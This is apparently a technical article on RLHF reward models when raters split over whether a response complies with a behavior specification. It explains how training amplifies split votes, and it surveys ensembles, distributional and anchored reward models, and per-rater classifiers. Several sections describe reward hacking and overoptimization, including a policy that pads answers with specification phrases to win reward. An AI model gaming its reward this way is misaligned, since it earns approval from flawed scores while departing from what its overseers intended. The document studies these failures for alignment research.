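# Reward model uncertainty as a limit on optimization where raters disagree about compliance

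## How does a contested compliance label reach the trained model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the *policy*, on people's judgments of its responses. Developers collect the judgments, fit a *reward model* that converts them into a numerical score, and then adjust the policy until its responses score higher. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have written behavior specifications, which describe how their models should behave. Where such a document exists, a rater's judgment is a *compliance label*, a verdict on whether a response follows the specification or on which of two responses follows it better.

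Raters often disagree with one another. A *contested item* is a request and its candidate responses on which raters disagree. The reward model still gives each response a single score, and training pushes that score upward. Researchers have therefore proposed estimating the score's uncertainty and lowering the reward where it is high. To judge these proposals, we need to know how a split vote affects the trained model without this adjustment.

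### From the specification to a score

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) presented the company's specification, the Model Spec, as intended guidelines for the researchers and AI trainers who work on RLHF. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target to train toward and evaluate against. The Spec's worked examples usually pair a compliant response with a violating one, often close to a decision boundary. For example, when a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the compliant response supplies the plan, while the violating one first asks the user to justify the business ethically. The 2026 article lists "ambiguities where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior" among the usual causes of revisions. Raters who have all read the document carefully can therefore give conflicting labels.

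*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how compliance labels were made for an evaluation, not for training. For each of 596 prompts, the OpenAI team wrote hypothetical responses, which people marked compliant or noncompliant. The team then checked whether a short rubric led to the same verdict. Where the two conflicted, reviewers looked for an error in the rubric, in the automated grader's reading of it, or in the human label. This procedure suits a benchmark, which needs an answer key, but it has no outcome for cases where both verdicts are defensible. The scoring of the evaluated models also discards the spread in ratings. An automated grader rates each response five times from 1 to 7, and the response is labeled compliant if the median is 6 or above, so ratings of 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7 produce the same label as five 7s.

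Reward models mostly learn from pairs of responses to the same request, with a label for the better response. Developers can ask raters to compare two responses directly, or they can pair a compliant response with a noncompliant one. *SpecAlign* (2026) does the latter with synthetic data. Two doctoral students and a separate language model checked a sample of its pairs for whether the chosen response satisfied the specification and the rejected one violated it, and their agreement was high. High agreement is to be expected on pairs built to be clear-cut, and it does not show how often raters would agree on borderline requests. The rater can also be a model. Anthropic says in its January 2026 account of the new constitution for its Claude models that Claude itself ranks possible responses for use in training.

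To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and attach a part that returns one number, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain in their survey for statisticians. The link between that number and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

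Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap brings the probability closer to one. Training searches for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 100 to both scores changes nothing. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can determine only differences in reward. A single score therefore does not measure how compliant a response is.

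### Six votes to four

Suppose a user sends a request near the edge of what the specification allows. Response A is a full answer and response B is a refusal. Ten raters compare them for compliance; six choose A and four choose B.

If the developer keeps all ten votes, training fits the gap d by maximizing 6·ln logistic(d) + 4·ln logistic(−d). The maximum is at logistic(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The fitted model predicts that a rater will choose A 60% of the time, which exactly matches the split among these ten raters.

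If the developer records only the majority verdict, "A is better", the likelihood keeps rising as the gap widens, with no finite maximum. The gap's final size depends on how long training runs and on what the model has learned from similar requests. If the model ends up 95% sure of A, the gap is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, about seven times as large as before, although the raters are the same ten people. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) object to hard labels because a preference held with probability 0.51 and one held with probability 0.99 enter the loss as the same label.

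The last stage trains the policy against these scores. Left to maximize reward alone, the policy can drift far from sensible text into regions where the reward model is unreliable, so developers subtract a penalty for drift. The standard objective is

maximize: mean reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model as it stood before this training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy π has moved from it: take the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes each response than the old one did, and average over the new policy's responses. The *KL coefficient* β sets the price of moving, so a small β means strong optimization. (Notation varies. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), β stands for the inverse quantity, and a large value means a strong push.) For a request x and response y the objective has a known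 optimum:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Training multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. With only two responses, A and B, the log-odds of A over B in the trained policy equal the log-odds in the reference policy plus the reward gap divided by β.

Take a reference policy that gives A and B equally often, and set β = 0.1. With all ten votes kept, the log-odds become 0.405/0.1 = 4.05, so A is about 58 times as likely as B. The trained model gives the full answer about 98% of the time. With the majority label the log-odds are 29.4, and the refusal appears about once in six trillion responses. Other values of β lead to very different models:

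| KL coefficient β | Share of refusals, all ten votes kept (gap 0.405) | Share of refusals, majority label only (gap 2.94) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 0.00004% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | about 1 in 6 trillion |
| 0.05 | 0.03% | below 1 in a trillion trillion |

The 98% figure follows from the size of the reward gap relative to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The trained model reproduces the raters' vote split only at β = 1.

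Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that if a share p of raters prefers a response, its probability under the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β), where π_ref is its probability under the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from that model. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises vote shares to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, an 80–20 split at β = 0.1 gives the majority response a probability of 99.9999%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats the extreme case with no drift penalty, where a reward model that accurately reflects a 51–49 split still leads to a policy that always gives the majority's response.

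So a split vote can become near-certain behavior even when the reward model contains no error. The exaggeration arises when the policy is trained on the reward, because optimization keeps shifting the policy toward the response with the higher reward until the drift penalty stops it, even if the difference in reward is small and correct. A more accurate reward model would not prevent this. In the majority-label case, some of the exaggeration occurs earlier, since the reward model predicts 95% agreement where 60% of raters agreed, but it still ranks the two responses as most raters did.

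The result also depends on how often the reference policy already gives the full answer. If it does so only 10% of the time, the same votes and β = 0.1 raise that to about 87%; from 1%, they raise it to about 37%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies a different behavior with the same mathematics, finds that the shift scales with the reference policy's variance, the product of the two responses' probabilities. A model that already strongly favors one response therefore moves little. The even split in the example is an assumption rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because a model is likely to have no strong preference on borderline requests.

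Two other simplifications make the numbers approximate. A real reward model fits all requests together, and its score for A depends on features that A shares with thousands of other responses, so the score gap on any one item can differ greatly from the gap its own votes imply. The formula gives the result at the optimum, but training stops before then, so a short run may leave many more refusals in place than the table suggests.

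Whether amplification is a fault depends on why the four raters dissented. The drift penalty both holds the policy near the reference and keeps its responses varied, and Slocum and colleagues tested an objective that separates these two effects. At one setting, it reproduces the population's split exactly, apart from the influence of the reference policy. Their best results, however, lay between that setting and standard training, and they suggest noisy labels as a reason. If the dissenters misclicked, amplification removes their mistakes, much as a majority vote would. A model that refuses the same request four times in ten, at random, is also hard to call compliant on anyone's reading, and OpenAI gives predictability as one reason for having detailed rules. The case against amplification is stronger if the four raters read the specification carefully and understood it differently. The developer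 then ships a nearly uniform behavior, and nothing in the model's output shows that 40% of the raters thought it the less compliant choice.

### Amplification and reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means gaining reward from the reward model's errors without improving by the standard that the reward stands for. In the example, the policy might find a third response, C, a long answer sprinkled with phrases from the specification, which the reward model scores above both A and B. No rater ever saw C, and most would call it noncompliant. If raters then label what the policy now produces, they will split six to four again under pure amplification, whereas under reward hacking their approval will have fallen.

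*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of what happens under continued optimization against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for human raters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Both the proxy and gold scores rise at first, but with further optimization the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score levels off and then falls. They call this decline *overoptimization*.

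Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score follows d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning. The coefficient a describes the initial gain and b the damage, so under best-of-n the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more training data also helped. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. It acted like stopping the run early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

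Overoptimization can occur even when the labels contain no disagreement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the labels always favored the response that the gold model scored higher, yet overoptimization still appeared. They also calculated the effect of random noise in the proxy alone. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, with quality normally distributed and the noise either normal or bounded, then a fixed, or very nearly fixed, fraction of each gain in proxy score is real. That fraction is one half when quality and noise have equal variance. The proxy score then overstates the improvement, but the gold score never turns downward. They attribute the downturn they observed mainly to the policy producing responses outside the range on which the reward model was trained. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not beyond its range.

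*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) ties the limit to the amount of data. It repeats the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In its theory, the achievable gain grows roughly with √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimization brings no more gain and risks exploiting the proxy. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the growth in M closely matched the prediction. The pattern held, with a somewhat looser fit, when labels were drawn at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that 33.6% contradicted the gold ranking. However, the experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy, and the random labels imitate a single judge making errors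 rather than raters who read a rule differently.

Amplification and hacking are still hard to tell apart in one case. Gao and colleagues note a second possible mismatch, between the labels and what people intended, which their design cannot capture. Suppose the drafters of the specification meant the request to be refused, but six of ten raters missed this. The reward model reproduces the labels faithfully, and the policy gives the full answer 98% of the time. The policy is then earning reward for behavior the drafters did not want, which counts as hacking by their standard but not by the raters'.

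### Two kinds of uncertainty

Methods that lower an uncertain reward need a definition of what is uncertain. *Rater disagreement*, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread in the labels that remains no matter how many are collected. *Model uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about the right score that comes from limited data and would shrink with more data.

The ten votes reflect both model uncertainty and disagreement among raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* treats raters as a sample from a larger population. On that view, six votes out of ten for A are compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 31% to 83%, by a standard 95% interval. An evenly divided population would produce six or more votes for A in 38% of such samples. This model uncertainty matters a good deal here because, if the true share had been 40%, a correct reward model at β = 0.1 would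 have led to refusals 98% of the time. If a thousand raters voted and six hundred chose A, the interval would narrow to between 57% and 63%. The developer would then have hardly any doubt about the right score, but the raters would be as divided as before.

Model uncertainty can also be large where raters would all agree, because the training data contain nothing similar. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size on the same data, varying only the random seeds. Their accuracies on held-out data were close, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points depending on task and model size. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time on both a summarization and a dialogue task. In those cases the choice depended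 on the random seed, because the training data did not determine it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes two problems with the labels, rater mistakes and real ambiguity of preference, from the shift that occurs when the trained policy writes responses unlike any that the reward model has seen.

A conventional reward model captures none of this. A gap of 0.405 may mean that six raters in ten firmly favor the full answer and four firmly oppose it, that all ten are close to indifferent, or that the reward model has seen too few similar requests to separate the responses further. The policy objective uses the same 0.405 in all three cases and, at β = 0.1, turns it into 98%.

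## Which reward models can tell that raters disagreed?

Developers who want an uncertainty estimate often train several reward models for the same task, called an *ensemble*, and compare their scores. They treat a wide spread in scores as a sign that the score is unreliable. This sign can fail when raters disagreed about a request, because the models can still give it similar scores.

### What an ensemble's spread measures

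Take again the request on which six raters chose the full answer, A, and four chose the refusal, B. Every member of an ensemble learns from these ten votes, and every member that fits them well arrives near the same gap of 0.405. The small number of raters still leaves the gap uncertain. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the value that unlimited votes would give, is about

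1 / √(n · p(1 − p)),

where n is the number of votes and p is the share for A. With ten votes this comes to 0.65, more than the gap itself, and members that each learn from a different random resample of the votes would scatter about that widely. With a thousand votes it is 0.065. By then the members nearly coincide, while four raters in ten still prefer the refusal.

The law of total variance separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Count a vote as 1 for A and 0 for B, and let p_k be the probability that member k assigns to A. Then

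variance of a vote = average of p_k(1 − p_k) over the members + variance of p_k between the members.

The first term is the rater disagreement that the ensemble members predict. The second is model uncertainty, which is the only thing an ensemble's spread measures.

| Item | Disagreement predicted within members | Spread between members |
|---|---|---|
| Six-to-four split, 10 votes | 0.216 | 0.024 |
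| Six-to-four split, 1,000 votes | 0.2398 | 0.0002 |
| Unfamiliar responses: half the members give A 95%, half give it 5% | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |

Ensembles suit the unfamiliar responses in the last row, where raters might all agree if anyone asked them.

How well an ensemble identifies contested items also depends on whether the developer measures its spread in probabilities or in scores. The variance between members' probabilities is about p(1 − p)/n, which is largest for an even split, so the ensemble can still rank contested items above agreed ones if all have the same number of votes. But policy training uses the scores, which vary least where raters are most divided. With 100 votes per item, the standard error of the score gap is 0.20 for a 60–40 split and 0.46 for a 95–5 split. Both calculations treat each item separately, which a real network does not, so they indicate only a tendency.

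A study outside language modeling shows how far the probability scale can help. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, used photographs of faces that ten people each had labeled with one of eight emotion categories. They fine-tuned five copies of a vision model on the majority labels, with different random seeds, and split the uncertainty in the same way as above, using entropy in place of variance:

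entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + remainder.

The remainder measures how much the members differ. Inoshita and Ueno compared both parts with the raters' disagreement by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they match. The correlation was 0.657 for the average entropy within members and 0.586 for the remainder, so members tended to differ more where raters disagreed more. This is plausibly because the majority label on an ambiguous face could easily have been different, so models with different seeds draw the boundary differently there. The result weakens any claim that ensembles cannot detect disagreement, although it concerns probabilities over emotions and not reward scores.

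An older test of language reward models was less encouraging. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built ensembles from small pretrained models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained model with its own randomly initialized final layer. The training data were people's choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. For each member, they randomly gave every comparison a weight of 0 or 2, so the members trained on different halves of the data.

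Gleave and Irving first used the ensemble's spread to choose which comparisons to label, up to 4,096 of them. This worked no better than choosing at random. Choosing the pairs whose predicted probability was nearest to one half did not help either. Gleave and Irving suspect that this method picks pairs that people disagree about, and that the labels for those pairs teach the model little.

To test whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, they replaced the human raters with a model trained on the full set of human comparisons. This model sampled labels from its own predicted probabilities, so the label noise on every pair was known exactly. They then trained ensembles on part of the data and compared the members' spread with the ensemble's actual error, measured as the KL divergence between predicted and true label probabilities. The Spearman correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and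 0.36 with 42, so the spread explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

Gleave and Irving blame the common starting point, since ensemble members fine-tuned from one pretrained model stay similar to one another. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models with different pretraining seeds often choose different responses, which fits this explanation. Gleave and Irving's experiment tested whether the ensemble's spread tracked model error, as it is meant to, but not whether it also tracked disagreement among raters.

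### What raters disagree about

The within-member term can be computed from a single reward model. A model that gives A a 60% chance of being preferred implies a divided vote, so a developer might treat a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on human labels.

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets of requests that came mostly from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four people compared each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. They converted the HelpSteer2 scores into preferences, treating a difference of one point as slight and a larger difference as strong. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was strong. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of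 the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Raters held strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The public files omit much of the disagreement among raters. Both datasets were released with the labels already combined across raters, and the HelpSteer2 release left out the pairs with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels from the datasets' creators and released them.

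They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
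| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

When three of the researchers labeled the same 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (Cohen's κ of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect raters' individual preferences rather than carelessness. The error category is still sizable, partly because some raters notice mistakes that others miss, or weigh the same mistake differently.

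Disagreement over whether to comply or refuse matters most for behavior specifications. In one example, a user designing a video game about overthrowing the United States government asks which concepts to include. One response refused, the other engaged with the idea, and the raters split. Such cases make up about 2% of all MultiPref pairs and 1% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, if the sampled shares hold throughout. Most of the disagreement that a reward model could learn from these datasets is about length and format. The raters also had no specification to apply, because they were stating a preference or judging helpfulness. A specification might settle some of these disputes, for instance by fixing a default length, but it would create others over what its wording means. The kinds of disputes also depend on the mix of requests. Disputes over which of two kinds of refusal is better are common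 in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

### Large gaps on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models from the open language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They trained one version on the combined label for each pair and another on each rater's individual label.

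The gap between a model's two scores did not reveal disagreement, because it was not much smaller on diverging pairs than on pairs where raters agreed. One model, trained on the combined labels in HelpSteer2, predicted a helpfulness score for each response. Its two scores differed by an average of 1.57 points on pairs where raters agreed, 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on pairs with strong preferences in both directions, or 85% of the gap on agreed pairs. The difference fell to 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie. A small gap was therefore some evidence that two responses were similar, but the gap was almost as large when raters sharply disagreed as when they agreed.

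Training on every rater's label made the Bradley-Terry models less confident. The average probability they gave the higher-scoring response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed MultiPref pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. Diverging pairs still looked much like agreed ones, probably because a reward model scores a new pair by the features it shares with others. If most raters across the dataset favor longer answers, a pair that differs greatly in length gets a large score gap even when the raters of that pair disagreed. The experiment did not isolate this effect, so the explanation is an inference.

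Zhang and colleagues measure detection by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen sharply divided pair as more likely to be divided than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Perfect detection gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. When a small score gap was treated as a sign of disagreement, every single-value reward model scored between 0.40 and 0.49, including two large off-the-shelf models.

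An AUROC below 0.5 means that the signal tended to rank pairs in the wrong order. The lowest, 0.400, belongs to Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model whose score gaps on MultiPref tended to be larger on pairs that divided raters. Reversing the rule would have given an AUROC of 0.600, so the scores did contain some information about disagreement. But a developer could find out which way to use it only by having several raters label the same pairs.

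### Predicting a spread instead of a number

A *distributional reward model* predicts a range of scores for each response. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) designed one to handle what they call hidden context, which is anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity and how the rater interprets an instruction.

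Their mean-and-variance form predicts a normal distribution for each response, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When a rater prefers response a to response b, the training loss is

−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a score drawn for a exceeds one drawn for b. A split vote can lower this probability through a small difference in means or through a large spread, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula offers only the first option.

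The categorical form drops the bell curve. It fixes a row of evenly spaced scores u_1 to u_n and predicts a probability for each, so it can represent a response that some raters love and others reject. Its loss is

−log Σ_i Σ_j P(u_i | a) · P(u_j | b) · w_ij,

where w_ij is 1 if u_i is greater than u_j, one half if they are equal and 0 otherwise. This is again the negative logarithm of the probability that a draw for a beats a draw for b.

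Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that the predicted spread is different from model uncertainty, so it may remain even with unlimited comparisons. They checked this on an artificial problem in which each option is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone values an option at its own number. From 0.8 upward, a hidden coin flip makes its value either zero or twice its number. The distributional models correctly predicted a large variance only in the upper range.

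To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, they borrow r² from regression:

r² = variance of the predicted means / (variance of the predicted means + average predicted variance).

The closer this number is to 1, the more of the variation in a response's value comes from its text rather than from something outside the text.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance form, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical form gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both forms detected the mixture of two standards, although neither received the label saying which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the spread to rank down responses to jailbreak prompts, but that tests penalties, not detection.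 The two forms give very different r² values for the same data, so r² is useful for comparing datasets under one form but has little meaning alone. The mixture is also cruder than most disputes over a specification, because it resembles one group of raters who put helpfulness first and another who put safety first, with nobody in between.

### What votes leave undetermined

The mean-and-variance form has a weakness that more comparisons cannot cure. For the six-to-four item, the loss is lowest when

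(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) = 0.253,

because Φ(0.253) = 0.6. A difference in means of 0.36 with standard deviations of 1 satisfies this. So does a difference of 3.6 with standard deviations of 10. The votes fit both equally well, yet the variance is 100 times as large in the second case, and any penalty based on it would change accordingly.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in general form. As in the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to every mean leaves all predicted votes unchanged. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number now also leaves them unchanged, because the formula no longer fixes the amount of noise. Since raters compare responses to the same request, the scale could in principle differ from one request to the next without changing any predicted vote. Only the network's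 shared parameters link the scales of different requests. A single comparison also cannot show which of the two responses people disagree about, because only the sum σ_A² + σ_B² enters the formula.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons are not enough, in general, to recover each response's average value across hidden contexts, or even to rank responses correctly by that average. A comparison records which response a rater prefers but not by how much, so four raters who see a grave violation count no more than four who hardly care.

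Labels that record how strongly raters prefer a response supply some of the missing information. Zhang and colleagues use the full set of possible answers in their own mean-and-variance model, which treats the difference between two responses' scores as normally distributed. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. The probability of each range is the predicted share of raters giving that answer, and training minimizes the KL divergence between the predicted and actual shares. During training only, the model also allows a rater's scores for two similar responses to be correlated, with a correlation that grows with the share of raters who called the pair a tie.

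The cut points help to fix the scale. With standard deviations of 1 and a difference in means of 0.36, about 27% of raters should call the pair a tie and 30% should report a strong preference in either direction. If the standard deviations and the difference in means are ten times as large, those shares should be 3% and 92%. The two cases are easy to tell apart using graded votes, but not using bare votes.

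Ratings of individual responses carry even more information. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 to predict what share of raters would give a response each score from 1 to 5. They measure divisiveness by multiplying the predicted shares for 1 and 5. The product is 0.16 if 40% of raters would choose each extreme and zero if everyone would choose 3.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
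|---|---|---|
| Skywork (27 billion parameters) | 0.494 | – |
| Nemotron (70 billion parameters) | 0.400 | – |
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Helpfulness score, combined labels | – | 0.488 |
| Helpfulness score, every label | – | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, bare votes | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 0.615 | 0.582 |
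| Five-way classifier | – | 0.648 |

All three distributional models did better than chance, and the one trained on ratings of single responses did best. Some of the differences are too small to interpret. If raters were sharply divided on 15% of the 500 HelpSteer2 test pairs, or about 75 pairs, chance alone would shift an AUROC by roughly 0.04. Graded labels therefore have no demonstrable advantage over bare votes on HelpSteer2, although they look better on MultiPref.

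The model with graded labels learned a spread and was still about as accurate as the Bradley-Terry models, choosing the response that raters preferred 66.4% of the time on MultiPref and 68.4% on HelpSteer2. The bare-vote version did so only 53.3% and 57.4% of the time. Its lower accuracy may be due to the particular setup, since Siththaranjan and colleagues, who devised the loss, found that it did not reduce accuracy on helpfulness comparisons.

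Even the best result, 0.648, is weak. Given a random sharply divided pair and a random agreed pair, the classifier would rank the agreed pair as more divisive more than a third of the time. Suppose 150 of 1,000 pairs are sharply divided and the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups. A threshold that wrongly flags a fifth of the other 850 pairs, or 170, would catch only about 57 of the 150 sharply divided ones. Three out of four flagged pairs would be false alarms.

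Detection was better in the study of facial expressions. Entropy within the ensemble's members identified images with high disagreement with an AUROC of 0.897, and a single model that Inoshita and Ueno trained on the distribution of votes reached 0.910. But they had ten votes for every image and a fixed set of eight categories, whereas reward models have to predict disagreement about open-ended text from three to five labels.

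The most divisive cases may also be easier to find than the average suggests. Zhang and colleagues ran the five-way classifier on responses to requests from WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, and read the 50 requests with the highest predicted divisiveness. For 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused. Such splits explained only 4% of the diverging pairs they sampled from HelpSteer2, so the classifier gave its top scores disproportionately to disputes about compliance. However, the researchers judged these requests by reading them, without votes from a group of raters.

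### Two anchors

Fang and colleagues resolve the undetermined scale by collecting two yes-or-no labels for each response in addition to the comparisons. These labels, which they call anchors, indicate whether the response's quality exceeds a lower threshold, τ_1, and a higher one, τ_2. For a behavior specification, the lower threshold might separate clear violations from everything else, and the higher one might mark clear compliance.

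The proof that two anchors suffice takes only a few lines. Let q_1 and q_2 be the probabilities that a response exceeds the two thresholds, and let z_1 and z_2 be the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, so that Φ(z_1) = q_1 and Φ(z_2) = q_2. Under the normal model, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ satisfy

μ − τ_1 = σ·z_1 and μ − τ_2 = σ·z_2.

These are two equations with two unknowns, and subtracting one from the other gives

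σ = (τ_2 − τ_1) / (z_1 − z_2), μ = τ_1 + σ·z_1.

With thresholds at −1 and 1, if 84% of raters place a response above the lower threshold and 16% place it above the higher one, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is nearly 4. Here, 40% of raters see a clear violation and another 40% see clear compliance.

Fang and colleagues train on both kinds of label together, using the share of raters who preferred each response as the target for the comparisons. They prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, the estimated means and spreads both converge to the true ones. The proof relies on the fact that any error in either quantity raises the expected anchor loss by at least a fixed multiple of the squared error. The smaller of the two datasets limits how fast the estimates converge, so a developer cannot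 make up for a shortage of anchors with more comparisons.

In their experiments, a mean-and-variance model without anchors performed about as well as Bradley-Terry. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, it scored 73.2% accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 71.7% for Bradley-Terry. Versions with anchors scored 78.4% to 82.1%. Gains on a second test, PPE-P, were smaller and less consistent, and one anchored version trained on MultiPref scored 58.2%, below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. Accuracy on RewardBench fell little when only half the anchors were available.

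They also trained policies against the MultiPref reward models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored the results with a larger reward model that stood in for true quality. Scores stayed high with the anchored models but soon declined with the unanchored mean-and-variance model, so predicting a variance was not enough to prevent the decline. The researchers attribute the decline to reward hacking.

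These gains are hard to attribute to better estimates of disagreement, because the anchor labels did not come from groups of raters. Fang and colleagues scored each response with an existing reward model or a language model acting as judge, and set the thresholds at quantiles of those scores. Each response therefore had only one label per threshold, so the labels contained no disagreement for the model to learn from. The anchors also added information from other models that the Bradley-Terry baselines lacked, and this alone could have raised accuracy. The predicted means and spreads did become less correlated, as one would hope if the model had separated quality from uncertainty, but the experiments did not compare the predicted spread with the actual split among human raters. The identification result holds whatever the source of the anchors, but testing whether it helps find contested items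 would require several people to answer the two threshold questions for each response.

### Keeping the raters apart

An ensemble misses a split vote when all its members learn from the same pooled labels. If each member learns from a different rater, the spread between the members' outputs is a prediction of rater disagreement. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) tried this in *Dealing with Disagreements*, before reward models for chatbots were common. One of their datasets contains 27,665 social media posts, each labeled as hate speech or not by at least three of 18 raters. These labels are closer to compliance labels than general preferences are, because the rater decides whether a post is hate speech, a concept the dataset's creators had defined in writing.

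"Dealing with Disagreements" compared a classifier trained on the majority label with several that predict each rater's label. One design trains a separate model per rater, and another shares a single network but gives each rater a small output layer, or head. The variance of the predicted labels across raters tracked actual disagreement better than two standard measures, the majority classifier's confidence and the variation in its output when parts of the network are switched off at random.

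The shared network also predicted the majority label slightly better than the classifier trained on that label. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for the classifier, and it took 22 minutes to train instead of 21. Eighteen separate models took 158 minutes to train and predicted the majority label worst, with an F1 score of 53.5, because some raters had labeled few posts. However, the spread of their predictions tracked disagreement slightly better than the shared network's did.

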